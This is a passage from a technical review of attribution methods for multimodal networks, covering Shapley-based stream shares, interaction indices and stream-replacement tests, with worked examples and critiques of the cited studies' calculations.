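A stream's length can change how it ranks against the others. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, scored models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, treating the video, the question and the answers as three streams. They were concerned that many small scores would add up and over-represent a long stream, so they also compared the average absolute score per feature. For the model InternVideo on one dataset, the video's share was the lowest of the three with sums (0.20) and the highest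 with averages (0.51). Averaging has its own bias, because adding frames that contribute nothing lowers the video's average. The sum describes the stream as a whole, while the average describes a typical frame.

### Negative contributions and even splits

Percentages make sense when every part adds to the whole, but a stream can also lower the output. If the recording has a Shapley value of 3 and the image has a value of −1, the output rises by 2, and dividing each value by that total gives shares of 150% and −50%. Using absolute values gives 75% and 25%, but values of 1.5 and 0.5 would give the same shares, even though both streams would then support the prediction. An engineer would want to distinguish these cases, because in the first the image is evidence against a fault. With values of 1 and −1, the signed shares are undefined because the total is zero, while the absolute shares are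 50% each and don't show that the streams cancel out.

Some recent studies take this into account. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) leaves out percentages for models with negative values. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use percentages only for display and warn that absolute values hide signs and cancellation. They find unusual predictions by comparing the signed values with those of other inputs.

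An even split between streams doesn't show that a network combined them. The recording and the image each get 50% in the additive, AND and OR detectors, although only the AND and OR detectors have an interaction. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025), a study of misinformation datasets, labels a sample "Modality-balance" when image and text have equal Shapley values. A sample that the model classifies correctly from either stream alone would therefore get the same label as one for which it needs both. An interaction can also be present when the split is uneven.

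When the streams have equal numbers of features, a split near 50% may not show that the network uses both, because noise of similar size in every feature would produce the same split. Shares far from 50% are harder to explain this way. Measuring how often MM-SHAP identifies the right stream requires classifiers for which the right stream is already known.

### MM-SHAP in music and speech models

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) applied MM-SHAP to two language models that answer multiple-choice questions about music. Qwen-Audio had an accuracy of 0.44 and an audio share of 0.23. MU-LLaMA was less accurate, at 0.30, but its audio share was 0.50. The paper concluded that balanced use of audio and text does not guarantee better performance.

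The individual scores make it doubtful that MU-LLaMA's even split reflects a balanced use of evidence. Its negative scores were as strong as its positive ones, and high scores were scattered across the recordings, even for questions about a single sound. Qwen-Audio's positive scores were more concentrated. When it answered that a clip contained a bell, for example, the positive audio scores for the word "bell" were often highest where the bell rang. Qwen-Audio therefore showed clearer signs of using the relevant sound, even though its audio share was lower.

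The study also gives some support for equalising the lengths. Removing an example from the prompt shortened the text, which reduced the number of audio segments, but the audio shares fell by only two or three percentage points. Morais and Fuentes still consider the best segment length and the best substitute for masked sound to be open problems.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) examined six speech recognition models that use both a speaker's voice and lip movements. On clean speech, the audio share was between 63% and 73% for most models. It fell to between 39% and 46% with babble noise at −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech. One model, Auto-AVSR, stayed at around 57% throughout. The researchers attribute this to its fusion step, which applies the same learned weights whatever the quality of the sound.

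They anticipated several objections to such shares. One of the models receives twice as many audio features as video features per second, so they masked its audio features in pairs. They also sampled 2,000 subsets per estimate and got similar results from a second estimation method, which makes sampling noise less likely to explain the results. They accept that replacing masked features with zeros may not represent an absent signal, but argue that consistent masking makes the trends comparable.

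This is a reasonable defence of comparing clean and noisy speech within one model, but it is less convincing for the size of any single share. Cappellazzo and colleagues describe an audio share of around 40% under severe noise as surprisingly high and infer a persistent bias towards audio. But absolute values also count audio features that make the chosen word less likely, and noisy sound could well produce many of these. The shares on clean speech raise a similar doubt, because the video share was around 30%, yet removing the video barely changed the error rate. The lip movements may have been redundant for these networks, or many small effects may have cancelled out, and the shares don't show which.

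Even studies that all use MM-SHAP may not calculate the same quantity. A model that writes text produces a separate set of Shapley values for each output token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, average the signed, rescaled scores over the output and then take absolute values. Both audio studies take absolute values first. If part of the input raises the probability of one word and lowers that of the next by the same proportion, the two effects cancel out in the first method but both count in the second.

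### Shares based on gradients

Before MM-SHAP, researchers had tried to use gradients to compare whole streams. In *Investigations on End-to-End Audiovisual Fusion*, Wand, Vu and Schmidhuber (2018) trained networks to recognize single words from sound and video of the speaker's mouth. They calculated the gradient of the correct word's score with respect to each input value, summed the absolute values within each frame and averaged these sums over frames. They reported the result for each stream separately rather than converting the two into percentages.

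For networks trained and tested at one noise level each, the video total rose from 3.92 on clean sound to 5.93 at −5 decibels, while the audio total fell from 1.82 to 1.42. These totals come from different networks, so the apparent shift from listening to lip-reading may not happen within any one network. In networks trained on all noise levels, both totals rose, video from 5.37 to 6.27 and audio from 1.87 to 2.05, so video's share rose only from 74% to 75%. Wand and colleagues concluded that the networks adapt to noise, but acknowledged that the irregular audio results might mean the process is more complicated.

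The comparison between streams is even harder to interpret. On clean sound, audio-only networks recognized 95.3% of words and video-only networks 83.0%, yet the combined network's video total was more than twice its audio total. The totals summed different numbers of values, 3,200 per video frame and 27 per audio frame, and those values were in different units. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, and multiplying the first layer's pixel weights by 255 to compensate, would leave every prediction unchanged but make the video gradients 255 times as large.

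Multiplying each gradient by its input value makes the scores independent of the input's units, because rescaling an input rescales its gradient by the inverse factor. *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms* (Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2024) does this with the embeddings of an audio-video classifier. It combines each stream's scores by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which discards the signs, and then converts the results into shares. But in the OR fault detector, input times gradient is zero for both streams, so the shares would be undefined.

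Yerramilli and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty for unequal shares. In the simplest classifier, the split between audio and video went from 74/26 to 50/50, while accuracy went from 42.2% to 42.0%. They suggest that accuracy may not capture the benefits of a balanced network. Another possibility is that training changed the scores without making the network use the video any better, and we can't tell from the even split which of these happened.

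## Can attribution methods measure the interaction between streams?

Attribution can be split evenly between two streams whether the network adds them up or depends on having both. Measuring the interaction distinguishes these cases, and for two whole streams it takes only four runs of the network. More complex methods are useful for finding which image patch interacts with which word, or for summarizing a whole dataset in a single number. They all start from the interaction computed from these four runs or from a closely related derivative.

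### Mixed derivatives

The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b shows how quickly the effect of input a changes as input b changes. MultiViz, a toolkit that Liang helped to develop for inspecting multimodal networks, uses it to look for interactions between streams. If each stream is a single number with 0 as its reference, and the function is smooth, the interaction equals the mixed derivative added up over the rectangle between the reference and the input:

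f(A,B) − f(A,0) − f(0,B) + f(0,0) = ∫₀ᴬ ∫₀ᴮ ∂²f/∂a∂b db da

If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, every interaction is zero and the function is additive. Conversely, any additive function g(a) + h(b) has a mixed derivative of zero, because differentiating with respect to a removes h(b), and differentiating the result with respect to b removes the rest. A smooth function therefore has an interaction exactly when its mixed derivative is non-zero somewhere.

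The criterion fails for networks built from ReLU units. Like the AND fault detector, the function ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so its interaction is 1. But its graph is a flat piece and a sloping piece that meet along the line a + b = 1. The mixed derivative is zero on both pieces, and the whole interaction comes from the line between them, where the derivative doesn't exist. A network that contains only linear layers and ReLU units is made up of linear pieces like these, so its mixed derivative is zero almost everywhere, however strongly its streams interact. A zero therefore doesn't rule out an interaction, although a non-zero value would still prove one.

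Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid the problem by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

Softplus, the smooth replacement for ReLU, gets closer to ReLU as β increases. The crease where ReLU's slope jumps becomes a narrow band where the mixed derivative is large. The network needs no retraining, and an earlier proof shows that the replacement barely changes its outputs or its single-feature scores.

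With β = 10, the interaction in the example is 0.86 instead of 1, and with β = 100 it is 0.99. It falls short because (1,0) and (0,1) lie exactly on the crease, where smoothing with β = 10 raises the output from 0 to 0.07. A smaller β takes less computation, but the attributions then describe a network that differs more from the one in use. Even after smoothing, the derivative at a single input can miss the interaction. At (1,1), well away from the crease, it is only about 0.0005 with β = 10, so a method has to accumulate the derivative along the path from the reference to the input.

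### Integrated Hessians and the XOR network

Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, applies integrated gradients twice. The integrated gradients score of input a is itself a function of all the inputs, so the same procedure can calculate how much input b contributed to that score. For two different inputs the result is

Γ(a,b) = (a − a′)(b − b′) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × ∂²f(x′ + st(x − x′))/∂a∂b ds dt

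where x′ is the reference, with components a′ and b′.

Integrated gradients can miss an interaction between two inputs, as an exclusive-or (XOR) network shows. Let f = a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. With (0,0) as the reference, both inputs score 0 at (0,0) because nothing differs from the reference. At (1,1), the gradient for each input falls from +1 to −1 along the path and averages to zero, so both inputs again score 0, even though the network has received two signals that cancel.

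The mixed derivative of this function is −2 and the double integral of st is ¼, so Γ(a,b) is −½ at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0). At (1,1), each input's score is 0, so subtracting the interaction leaves 0 − (−½) = +½. Each input raises the output on its own, and the interaction cancels the increase. Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that had learned XOR. That network's output was flat around all four combinations of inputs, so the mixed derivative there was zero and would not have revealed the interaction.

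The sizes of the pair terms need more careful interpretation than their signs. The terms add up to the change in output when both orders, Γ(a,b) and Γ(b,a), and the remainders are included, but the pair terms contain only part of the interaction.

| Network | Change in output | Interaction from four runs | Γ(a,b) + Γ(b,a) | Remainder for each stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
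| AND | 2 | +2 | +1 | ½ |
| OR | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1½ |
| XOR at (1,1) | 0 | −2 | −1 | ½ |

Janizek and colleagues interpret the remainder as the input's main effect. In the AND network this remainder is ½, although neither stream has any effect alone. The missing fraction also depends on the shape of the function. If the AND network computed 2a²b, its four outputs would not change, but the pair terms would add up to 8/9 instead of 1.

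Integrated Hessians is faster than most alternatives when there are many features, because graphics processors can calculate second derivatives in parallel, while most alternatives must run the network at least once for every pair of features. In a timing test with 500 features and 1,000 samples, Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would need 1,000 hours. With few features, Integrated Hessians was slower.

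The accuracy test for Integrated Hessians used a regression task with ten independent features and twenty pairwise effects. Researchers removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error rose. The paper's text reports that Integrated Hessians beat all four alternatives on every type of interaction, but the caption of its main figure lists the sampled Shapley index as an exception. Independent features also make the task easier than one with an image and a matching recording, because those streams are usually correlated.

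### Interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction of two inputs over the presence and absence of the others, extends to any number of inputs. If Δᵢⱼ(S) is the four-run difference for inputs i and j when the inputs in the set S are also present, the index is

Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

where n is the number of inputs. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues uses different weights, which for pairs are

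(2/n) Σ_S Δᵢⱼ(S) / C(n − 1, |S|)

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| items from n − 1. With two streams, the only possible S is the empty set, and both indices equal the ordinary interaction.

The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index differ when there are three or more streams. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when all three streams carry a signal. Each pair then has an interaction of 0 when the third stream is absent and 1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two cases equally, so each pair gets 1/2 and the total is 1½, although the output changes by only 1. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the first case a weight of 2/3 and the second 1/3, so each pair gets 1/3 and the total is 1. Only the Shapley-Taylor values can serve as parts of the output, though neither index is more correct as a description of the network.

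Calculating either index exactly takes 2ⁿ runs, where n is the number of inputs. Three streams need 8 runs and five need 32, but 50 image patches need more than 10¹⁵. Methods that divide a stream into many parts therefore have to estimate the index from a sample of those runs.

### From whole streams to patches and words

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) scores the interaction between each image patch and each word token as half the Shapley interaction index. It draws random sets of patches and tokens, masks everything outside each set, and averages Δᵢⱼ for each pair over the sets that contain neither the patch nor the token. The number of runs is proportional to the number of sets times the number of pairs. With 49 patches and 128 sets, one sample took 70 seconds on a laptop.

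Unlike a single percentage, a map of pair scores can show where a network went wrong. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network answered "orange" when asked for the colour of the top of a white bottle, and the map showed strong positive interactions between the question and colourful objects lower in the refrigerator. In another, the network correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", and negative interactions with the white dog outweighed the positive ones. Wang and Wang interpret the negative interactions as filtering out misleading evidence. Their examples include both right and wrong answers with mostly positive interactions, and both with mostly negative ones, so the sign alone doesn't indicate whether a network reasoned well.

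Wang and Wang's summary statistic is also hard to interpret. It divides the sum of the positive interactions by the sum of all absolute interactions, and they take values above 0.5 to mean that collaborative processing dominates. Their ten printed examples range from 0.41 to 0.62, but noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative, spread over hundreds of pairs, would produce about 0.5. In three of the examples, the printed total does not equal the combined size of the positive and negative parts, although the definition requires it to.

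The printed algorithm also weights the sets differently from the formula. The Shapley index gives each set size the same total weight. The algorithm instead draws every set with the same probability, so most draws contain about half of the features. This estimates the Banzhaf interaction index, another quantity from game theory. Wang and Wang do mention sampling evenly across sizes, which would come closer to the Shapley index.

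Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, choose the Banzhaf index deliberately. They study networks such as CLIP, which turn an image and a text into two embeddings and output their similarity. An image with most of its patches masked is unrecognisable, so the network's response to it reveals little about how it treats ordinary images. Their method, FIxLIP, keeps each token with a probability p that the user sets, and values above ½ favour nearly complete inputs. It then fits a simplified model to the outputs:

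v(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where M is the set of tokens that remain, and the sums run over the tokens and pairs in M.

For two whole streams, this model has four parameters to match four outputs, so the fit is exact and e_AB equals the ordinary interaction for any p. From the fit, FIxLIP derives a single-stream score of eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ, which is 2p for the AND detector. This score approaches the stream's main effect of 0 as p approaches 0, equals the Shapley value of 1 at p = ½, and approaches the occlusion score of 2 as p approaches 1.

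A CLIP network with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs of inputs, of which 5,880 join a patch to a token. Baniecki and colleagues save computation by encoding masked images and masked texts separately, then comparing every image with every text. Encoding 100 of each takes 200 encoder runs and gives 10,000 outputs. They report that this makes the estimate 5 to 20 times as efficient as the usual Shapley methods. The shortcut requires the two encoders to work independently, so it doesn't work for networks that mix their streams at an early layer.

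Baniecki and colleagues found that explanations with pair scores outperformed those with only single scores on photographs from two standard datasets. They extended two common tests for this comparison. One checks whether the explanation points to the right object, and the other tracks how the similarity changes as tokens are removed or restored. CLIP's streams interact by design, because its output is the product of the two embeddings after each is rescaled to the same length. Pair scores for such a network help locate the interaction but aren't needed to establish that it exists.

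Adding up pair scores doesn't generally recover the interaction between whole streams. Suppose the AND fault detector outputs 2 only when two slices of sound and two image patches are all present. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair a score of 2/3. The scores of the four pairs that join a slice to a patch add up to 8/3, but the interaction between the recording and the image is 2. As with shares based on single scores, the total depends on how finely the analyst divides each stream.

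### How the output scale changes the answer

As the additive fault detector showed, streams that do not interact in log-odds can interact in probability. The sign of that interaction depends on where the log-odds start. Suppose each of two streams adds 2 to log-odds of 0. The probabilities are 0.500 with neither stream, 0.881 with either and 0.982 with both, which gives

0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.28

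If the log-odds start at −4 instead, the probabilities are 0.018, 0.119 and 0.500, and the interaction is +0.28. The network treats the evidence the same way in both cases. The sign changes because the probability curve flattens near 1 and steepens as it rises from 0. A user may still need an explanation in probabilities, for instance when an alarm goes off at 90%, but an interaction in that explanation isn't evidence that the network combines the streams in any special way.

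Some interactions remain under every strictly increasing change of scale. On an additive scale, adding the recording has the same effect whether or not the image is present. In the AND network, adding the recording has no effect without the image and a positive effect with it, and no strictly increasing change of scale can make those effects equal. The same holds for the OR network, and for XOR, where the effect reverses. An interaction in which one stream turns the other's effect on or off, or reverses it, is therefore much stronger evidence than one in which it only makes the effect somewhat larger or smaller.

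### Three meanings of a negative interaction

Wang and Wang take a negative interaction to indicate conflict or redundancy. Saturation, in which an output reaches its ceiling, can produce one too.

| Cause | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: either sign is enough | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Saturation: each sign adds 2, but the output stops at 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
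| Conflict: each sign indicates a fault, but both together do not | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Conflict can be identified from the four outputs, because the output with both streams is lower than the output with one, but not from the interaction score alone. Redundancy and saturation produce identical outputs here, so distinguishing them requires weaker signals. At half strength, the saturating detector outputs 1 with either sign alone and 2 with both, so its interaction is zero. The OR detector, which computes 2(a + b − ab), outputs 1 with either sign alone and 1.5 with both, so its interaction is −0.5.

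The sign of the interaction also depends on which answer the analyst explains. The log-odds of "no fault" are the log-odds of "fault" with the sign reversed, so an interaction of −2 for one is +2 for the other. Either indication of damage is enough to declare a fault, while declaring the machine sound requires both to be absent. The same network therefore looks redundant or synergistic depending on the answer being explained.

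### InterSHAP and the glioma study

InterSHAP summarizes the interactions between whole streams as one percentage for a dataset. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) used it to examine the common explanation that multimodal networks succeed in cancer prognosis because they detect patterns visible only when two kinds of data are combined.

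Swift and colleagues used data on 575 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, affected 67 of them, and the other 508 had lower-grade tumours. One stream was microscope images of the tumour, and the other was the activity of 12,778 genes. An encoder turned each stream into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and four fusion designs received the same two embeddings. One joined them and passed them through hidden layers, one used cross-attention, one ("bilinear") compressed each embedding and multiplied the results number by number, and one used a learned gate. They trained each design with five random seeds and measured interactions on 115 patients they had kept out of training.

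Each network outputs a log-risk, whose exponential is the patient's relative risk of dying. Swift and colleagues measured interactions in the log-risk itself, because a sum of log-risks becomes a product of risks and would look like an interaction that the network had learned. The average embedding served as the reference for a missing stream. Four runs per patient, about three minutes in total for each design, gave

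φ_int = ½[f(A,B) − f(A,0) − f(0,B) + f(0,0)]

InterSHAP = Σ|φ_int| / Σ(|φ_A| + |φ_B| + |φ_int|)

where the sums run over the patients.

The terms given by the paper's formulas don't add up to the output, but its worked example obscures this. The example has outputs of 0 with neither stream, 0.4 with the images, 0.6 with the genes and 1.05 with both. The interaction is 0.05, so φ_int is 0.025. The paper gives φ_A = 0.425 and φ_B = 0.6, which add up with φ_int to 1.05. But its formula for φ_B gives ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (1.05 − 0.4) = 0.625, which raises the total to 1.075. The printed values include half of the interaction in the images' share and none in the genes' share.

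With the correct value, the three parts add up to 1.075 because φ_A and φ_B, which the paper calls main effects, are Shapley values and together already contain the whole interaction. Adding φ_int counts half of the interaction a second time, and the numerator contains only that half. In the example, the printed formula gives an interaction share of 2.3%, whereas dividing the output into true main effects (0.4 and 0.6) and an interaction (0.05) gives 4.8%. For the AND fault detector, whose entire output is interaction, the formula gives only 33%.

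One of the study's checks could not have exposed this, because it used a network that only adds two risk scores. The measured interaction was below 10⁻¹⁵, as it would be under either calculation. In another check, InterSHAP was 99.7% on synthetic data with an XOR rule, but the printed formula gives about 33% for an interaction without main effects. Swift and colleagues may therefore have computed InterSHAP differently from the way they describe it.

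| Fusion design | C-index | InterSHAP | Image share | Gene share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined embeddings | 0.636 | 4.8% | 42.2% | 53.0% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.0% | 43.2% | 53.8% |
| Bilinear | 0.819 | 3.7% | 36.8% | 59.5% |
| Gated | 0.807 | 4.5% | 43.7% | 51.8% |

The C-index is the probability that a network ranks a random pair of patients in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. If the reported values follow the printed formulas, a division into main effects and interaction would put the interaction between 5% and 10%, which is still small. For these networks, most of the departure from an average patient's log-risk comes from the two streams separately.

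Swift and colleagues' central finding is that better networks had equal or lower interaction, but there is little evidence that this holds generally. The rankings by performance and interaction have a correlation of −0.80, but with four networks, a random order would give a correlation at least that negative one time in six, and Swift and colleagues themselves advise caution. The pattern comes largely from the difference between one weak network and three good ones of nearly equal quality. The weak network fell well short of the published result it was meant to replicate, and further tuning raised its C-index to 0.71. In a separate cross-validation, the same design had an average InterSHAP of 1.05%, which would make it the lowest of the four instead of the highest.

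The choice of reference mattered more than the choice of fusion. For the cross-attention network, InterSHAP was 3.0% with average embeddings as the reference, 3.5% with embeddings from other patients and 12.1% with zeros. Swift and colleagues attribute the 12.1% to inputs unlike anything in the data, and suggest checking high values in other studies for the same artefact.

### Why a product can look like a sum

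Swift and colleagues favour the explanation that interaction is low because the better designs extract each stream's own signal more efficiently. Tissue structure and gene activity may also carry independent information about survival, or the separately trained encoders may already produce features that only need adding up. Attention might also filter out interactions that don't generalise, but Swift and colleagues consider this unlikely because the bilinear network "cannot suppress multiplicative terms by design" and still had a low InterSHAP.

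That argument fails, because a product can be almost additive. Suppose the bilinear network multiplies two numbers that both average 10, and for one patient both are 11. With the averages as the reference, the output is 100 with neither stream, 110 with either and 121 with both. The main effects are 10 each and the interaction is 1, or 4.8% of the total change. In general, if the values are the averages r and w plus deviations d and e,

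(r + d)(w + e) − rw = wd + re + de

and only the last term is an interaction. It is small whenever the deviations are small compared with the averages. The image features in this study are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so averages above zero are to be expected. Training can also shrink the weights on any product that doesn't help.

Using zero as the reference inflates the measure. In the example, the output is then 0 unless both streams are present, so the entire 121 counts as interaction.

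The study also doesn't rule out overfitting in the weak network. That network had 8.8 million parameters and was trained on about 460 patients, so some of its interaction may be fitted noise. Swift and colleagues argue against underfitting because better networks would then show more interaction, but overfitting would produce the pattern they found.

Swift and colleagues also found that patients with above-median interaction survived a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the others. Age, tumour type and general health explained part of the difference, but an association remained after adjustment. They suggest that high interaction may mark tumours whose appearance and genes indicate different prognoses. But the measure uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish such a conflict from synergy. Swift and colleagues stress that the values come entirely from the network's predictions,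 which are supposed to correlate with survival, so the values aren't independent evidence about the disease.

### Networks trained to seek synergy

If the glioma networks had little interaction because their training did not reward it, a training objective that does should increase it. Two methods provide a test. *InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) hides random parts of each stream before fusion and trains the network to produce consistent results from what remains. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (MIIB; Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives synergy its own sub-network and objective. Both papers report InterSHAP with and without these additions.

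| Method and dataset | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfMasking, UR-FUNNY | Humour detection | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| InfMasking, MIMIC | Health records | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| InfMasking, MUTE | Hateful memes | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| InfMasking, MAMI | Hateful memes | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| MIIB, UR-FUNNY | Humour detection | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| MIIB, MIMIC | Health records | 1.3% | 2.5% |

All six increases are statistically significant, over eight random seeds for InfMasking and fifteen for MIIB. Accuracy also rose, by 5.9 percentage points on each of the two meme datasets. More interaction therefore accompanied better performance, the opposite of the glioma result. But interaction stayed below 10% even in networks trained with an incentive to use synergy, including on memes, whose meaning often depends on the picture and caption together.

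These percentages are not directly comparable with those for glioma, because InfMasking averages each effect over the dataset before taking absolute values, so interactions of opposite sign cancel. In the XOR network, with ½ as the reference for each input, the interaction is +½ when only one input is on and −½ when both or neither are, and the main effects are zero. On equal numbers of all four input combinations, taking absolute values first gives an interaction share of 100%, or 33% with the formula printed in the glioma study. Averaging first makes every term zero, so the share is undefined. A low share calculated by averaging first could therefore hide strong interactions that change sign from sample to sample.

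The increase for InfMasking may also be partly due to how InterSHAP measures interaction. InterSHAP depends on how a network responds when a stream is missing, and InfMasking trains the network on inputs with parts missing. Some of the increase could therefore reflect more sensible behaviour on incomplete inputs rather than a change in how the network combines complete ones. MIIB doesn't use masking as its training signal, but it also showed increases on the same two datasets, of 1.5 and 1.2 percentage points, which makes it less likely that training on incomplete inputs explains the whole effect.

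The MIIB team repeated the analysis on two smaller datasets, with 686 and 138 test samples, and found the estimates too variable to compare methods. They interpret the gains on the larger datasets as richer complementary interactions. The percentages can't establish that, because an absolute value counts redundancy and synergy alike. The percentages also don't show whether the interactions help the network answer correctly, which would require measuring its accuracy after removing them.

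## What does replacing or removing a stream show?

The most direct way to measure how much a trained network relies on a stream is to replace the stream and run the network again. This test needs no rule for dividing credit between streams, but the result depends on which streams are replaced together and what replaces them.

### Removing streams one at a time

In the three fault detectors, removing either sign alone lowers the output by 1 in the additive network, 2 in the AND network and 0 in the OR network. Removing both lowers it by 2 in all three. The OR network must therefore use at least one of the signs, although removing either alone would suggest that it uses neither.

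With more streams, removing two at once may not be enough either. Suppose three sensors all detect the same fault, and the network outputs 2 if at least one of them does. Removing any one or two of them leaves the output at 2, and only removing all three lowers it.

Networks that detect prostate cancer from three types of MRI scan can show a similar pattern. *ShapKO* (Nizam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it. Removing the T2-weighted scan left an ordinarily trained network's AUC unchanged at 0.831, which on its own suggests that the network ignores that scan. But with only the T2-weighted scan, the same kind of network reached 0.656, where guessing would give 0.5. Although this figure varied a lot across the five test splits, it suggests that the network can use the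 scan when the others are missing.

### What to put in a stream's place

Each kind of replacement answers a different question and can produce inputs that the network never saw in training.

| Replacement | Question it answers | How the input can be unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | What does the network output for a blank signal? | A working sensor may never produce a blank signal |
| Average over the training data | How much does this signal's difference from the average matter? | An average image is a blur, and an average sound wave is close to silence |
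| The same stream from a random sample | Does the network need the signal that belongs to this sample? | Each signal is realistic, but the combination may be impossible |
| A sample that fits the other streams | Does the signal add anything the other streams don't already predict? | The combination is realistic only if the method for matching the streams is good |
| A generated substitute, such as the same recording with the knock edited out | Does the network respond to this one property? | The generator may leave traces or change something else |

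Suppose again that half of all machines have both a knock and a crack, and the rest have neither. For a machine with both signs, replacing the recording lowers the output by these amounts:

| Replacement for the recording | Additive | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (no knock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average (a knock of strength 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recordings of random machines, on average | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
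| Recordings of other machines with a crack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average and random recordings give the same result here only because each network's output changes linearly with the strength of the knock. If the AND network computed 2a²b, the average recording would lower the output by 1.5, while random recordings would lower it by 1 on average. The average recording contains a half-strength knock, which no real machine in the example produces.

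The last row is zero for every network because every machine with a crack also has a knock, so the substitute recording has a knock too. Substitutes that fit the image can't show whether a network relies on evidence that the image fully predicts. They measure what the recording adds to the image in this population of machines.

Random recordings do reveal the reliance, but half of the time they pair a crack with no knock, which never happened in training. The test correctly measures how this particular network responds to that pair, but nothing in training determined the response, so the same design might respond differently after another training run. (Mismatched pairs are also useful for calculating a network's closest additive approximation.)

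The choice between these options should depend on the purpose of the test. An engineer worried about a failing microphone wants to know how the detector handles an unnatural input, because a real failure would produce one. The best substitute in that case is a recording from a microphone that has failed. For deciding whether the microphone is worth its cost, a recording that fits the image is more informative.

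Researchers can also use substitutes during training, so that they aren't a new kind of input when the network is tested. Nizam and colleagues randomly replace streams during training with fixed placeholders, which are zeros, −1 or learned vectors depending on the task. They replace the most influential streams more often, so that the network learns to work without them. But this training also changes how the network uses its streams, so it can't show what an existing network relies on.

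### The Perceptual Score

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned random replacement into a measure for whole datasets. For each test sample, they keep all streams except one and take that stream from another sample chosen at random. They repeat this with five random choices per sample and calculate

(accuracy with all streams − accuracy with the stream shuffled) / Z

They propose two choices for Z. The first is the network's own accuracy, which gives the fraction of accuracy lost and helps compare networks on the same task. The second is 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. This helps compare tasks, because it measures the loss as a fraction of the most any network could gain over always giving that answer.

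LXMERT, one of the models in the MM-SHAP study, correctly answered 69.0% of a standard set of questions about images. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% with shuffled images and to 27.4% with shuffled questions, losses of 47% and 60% relative to the original accuracy. These add up to 107%, so we can't read them as shares of the accuracy. As in the AND network, each loss can include the whole of the same joint effect.

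Gat and colleagues used the score to find an unexpected weakness in CSS, then the most accurate model on VQA-CP, a dataset whose test answers deliberately follow a different pattern from its training answers. On yes/no questions, CSS scored 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with shuffled ones, so the images hardly mattered. For questions beginning with "has", the training answer was never "yes" but the test answer usually was. CSS creates extra training examples with altered images or questions and different answers, which made "yes" and "no" equally common for these questions. Gat and colleagues suspected that this new balance of answers, rather than the altered images and questions, explained the model's success. They trained an older model with the new answers but the original images and questions, and its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%.

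A second case involved SocialIQ, a dataset in which a model judges whether an answer to a question about a video is correct. Shuffling the videos lowered the standard model's accuracy only from 64.8% to 63.8%. Gat and colleagues then trained a classifier on the proposed answers alone, and it reached 68.7%. A ready-made tool for detecting positive and negative language reached 66.7% without training on the dataset, because correct answers tended to be positive. In both cases, the low score was a reason to investigate, and a further experiment revealed the cause.

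A low score is harder to interpret without such an experiment. Shuffling the image captions in a dialogue task did not change one model's score of 69.00 on a ranking measure. Gat and colleagues write that the models seem to ignore the captions, and that this suggests the captions are redundant. These are different explanations, because a network could ignore the captions completely, or it could use them whenever the image is unclear, like the OR network. Comparing the effect of shuffling both captions and images with the effect of shuffling images alone would help distinguish the two.

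A network's reliance on one stream can also change with the quality of the others. In a task of counting people from a photograph and a sound recording, shuffling the sound lowered performance by 3.8 points with sharp photographs and by more with poor ones. The paper reports a drop of 9.9 points for the poor photographs, but its own results of 72.5 and 66.6 differ by only 5.9.

Gat and colleagues also tested the score on artificial data in which the label depended on whether the product of two signals was positive. A small neural network classified every sample correctly, and shuffling either signal lowered its accuracy by about 50 points, to chance. A linear model, which cannot represent a product, was 48% accurate and had scores near zero for both signals. The signals were equally informative in both cases, so the score depended on how each model used them, as a measure of reliance should.

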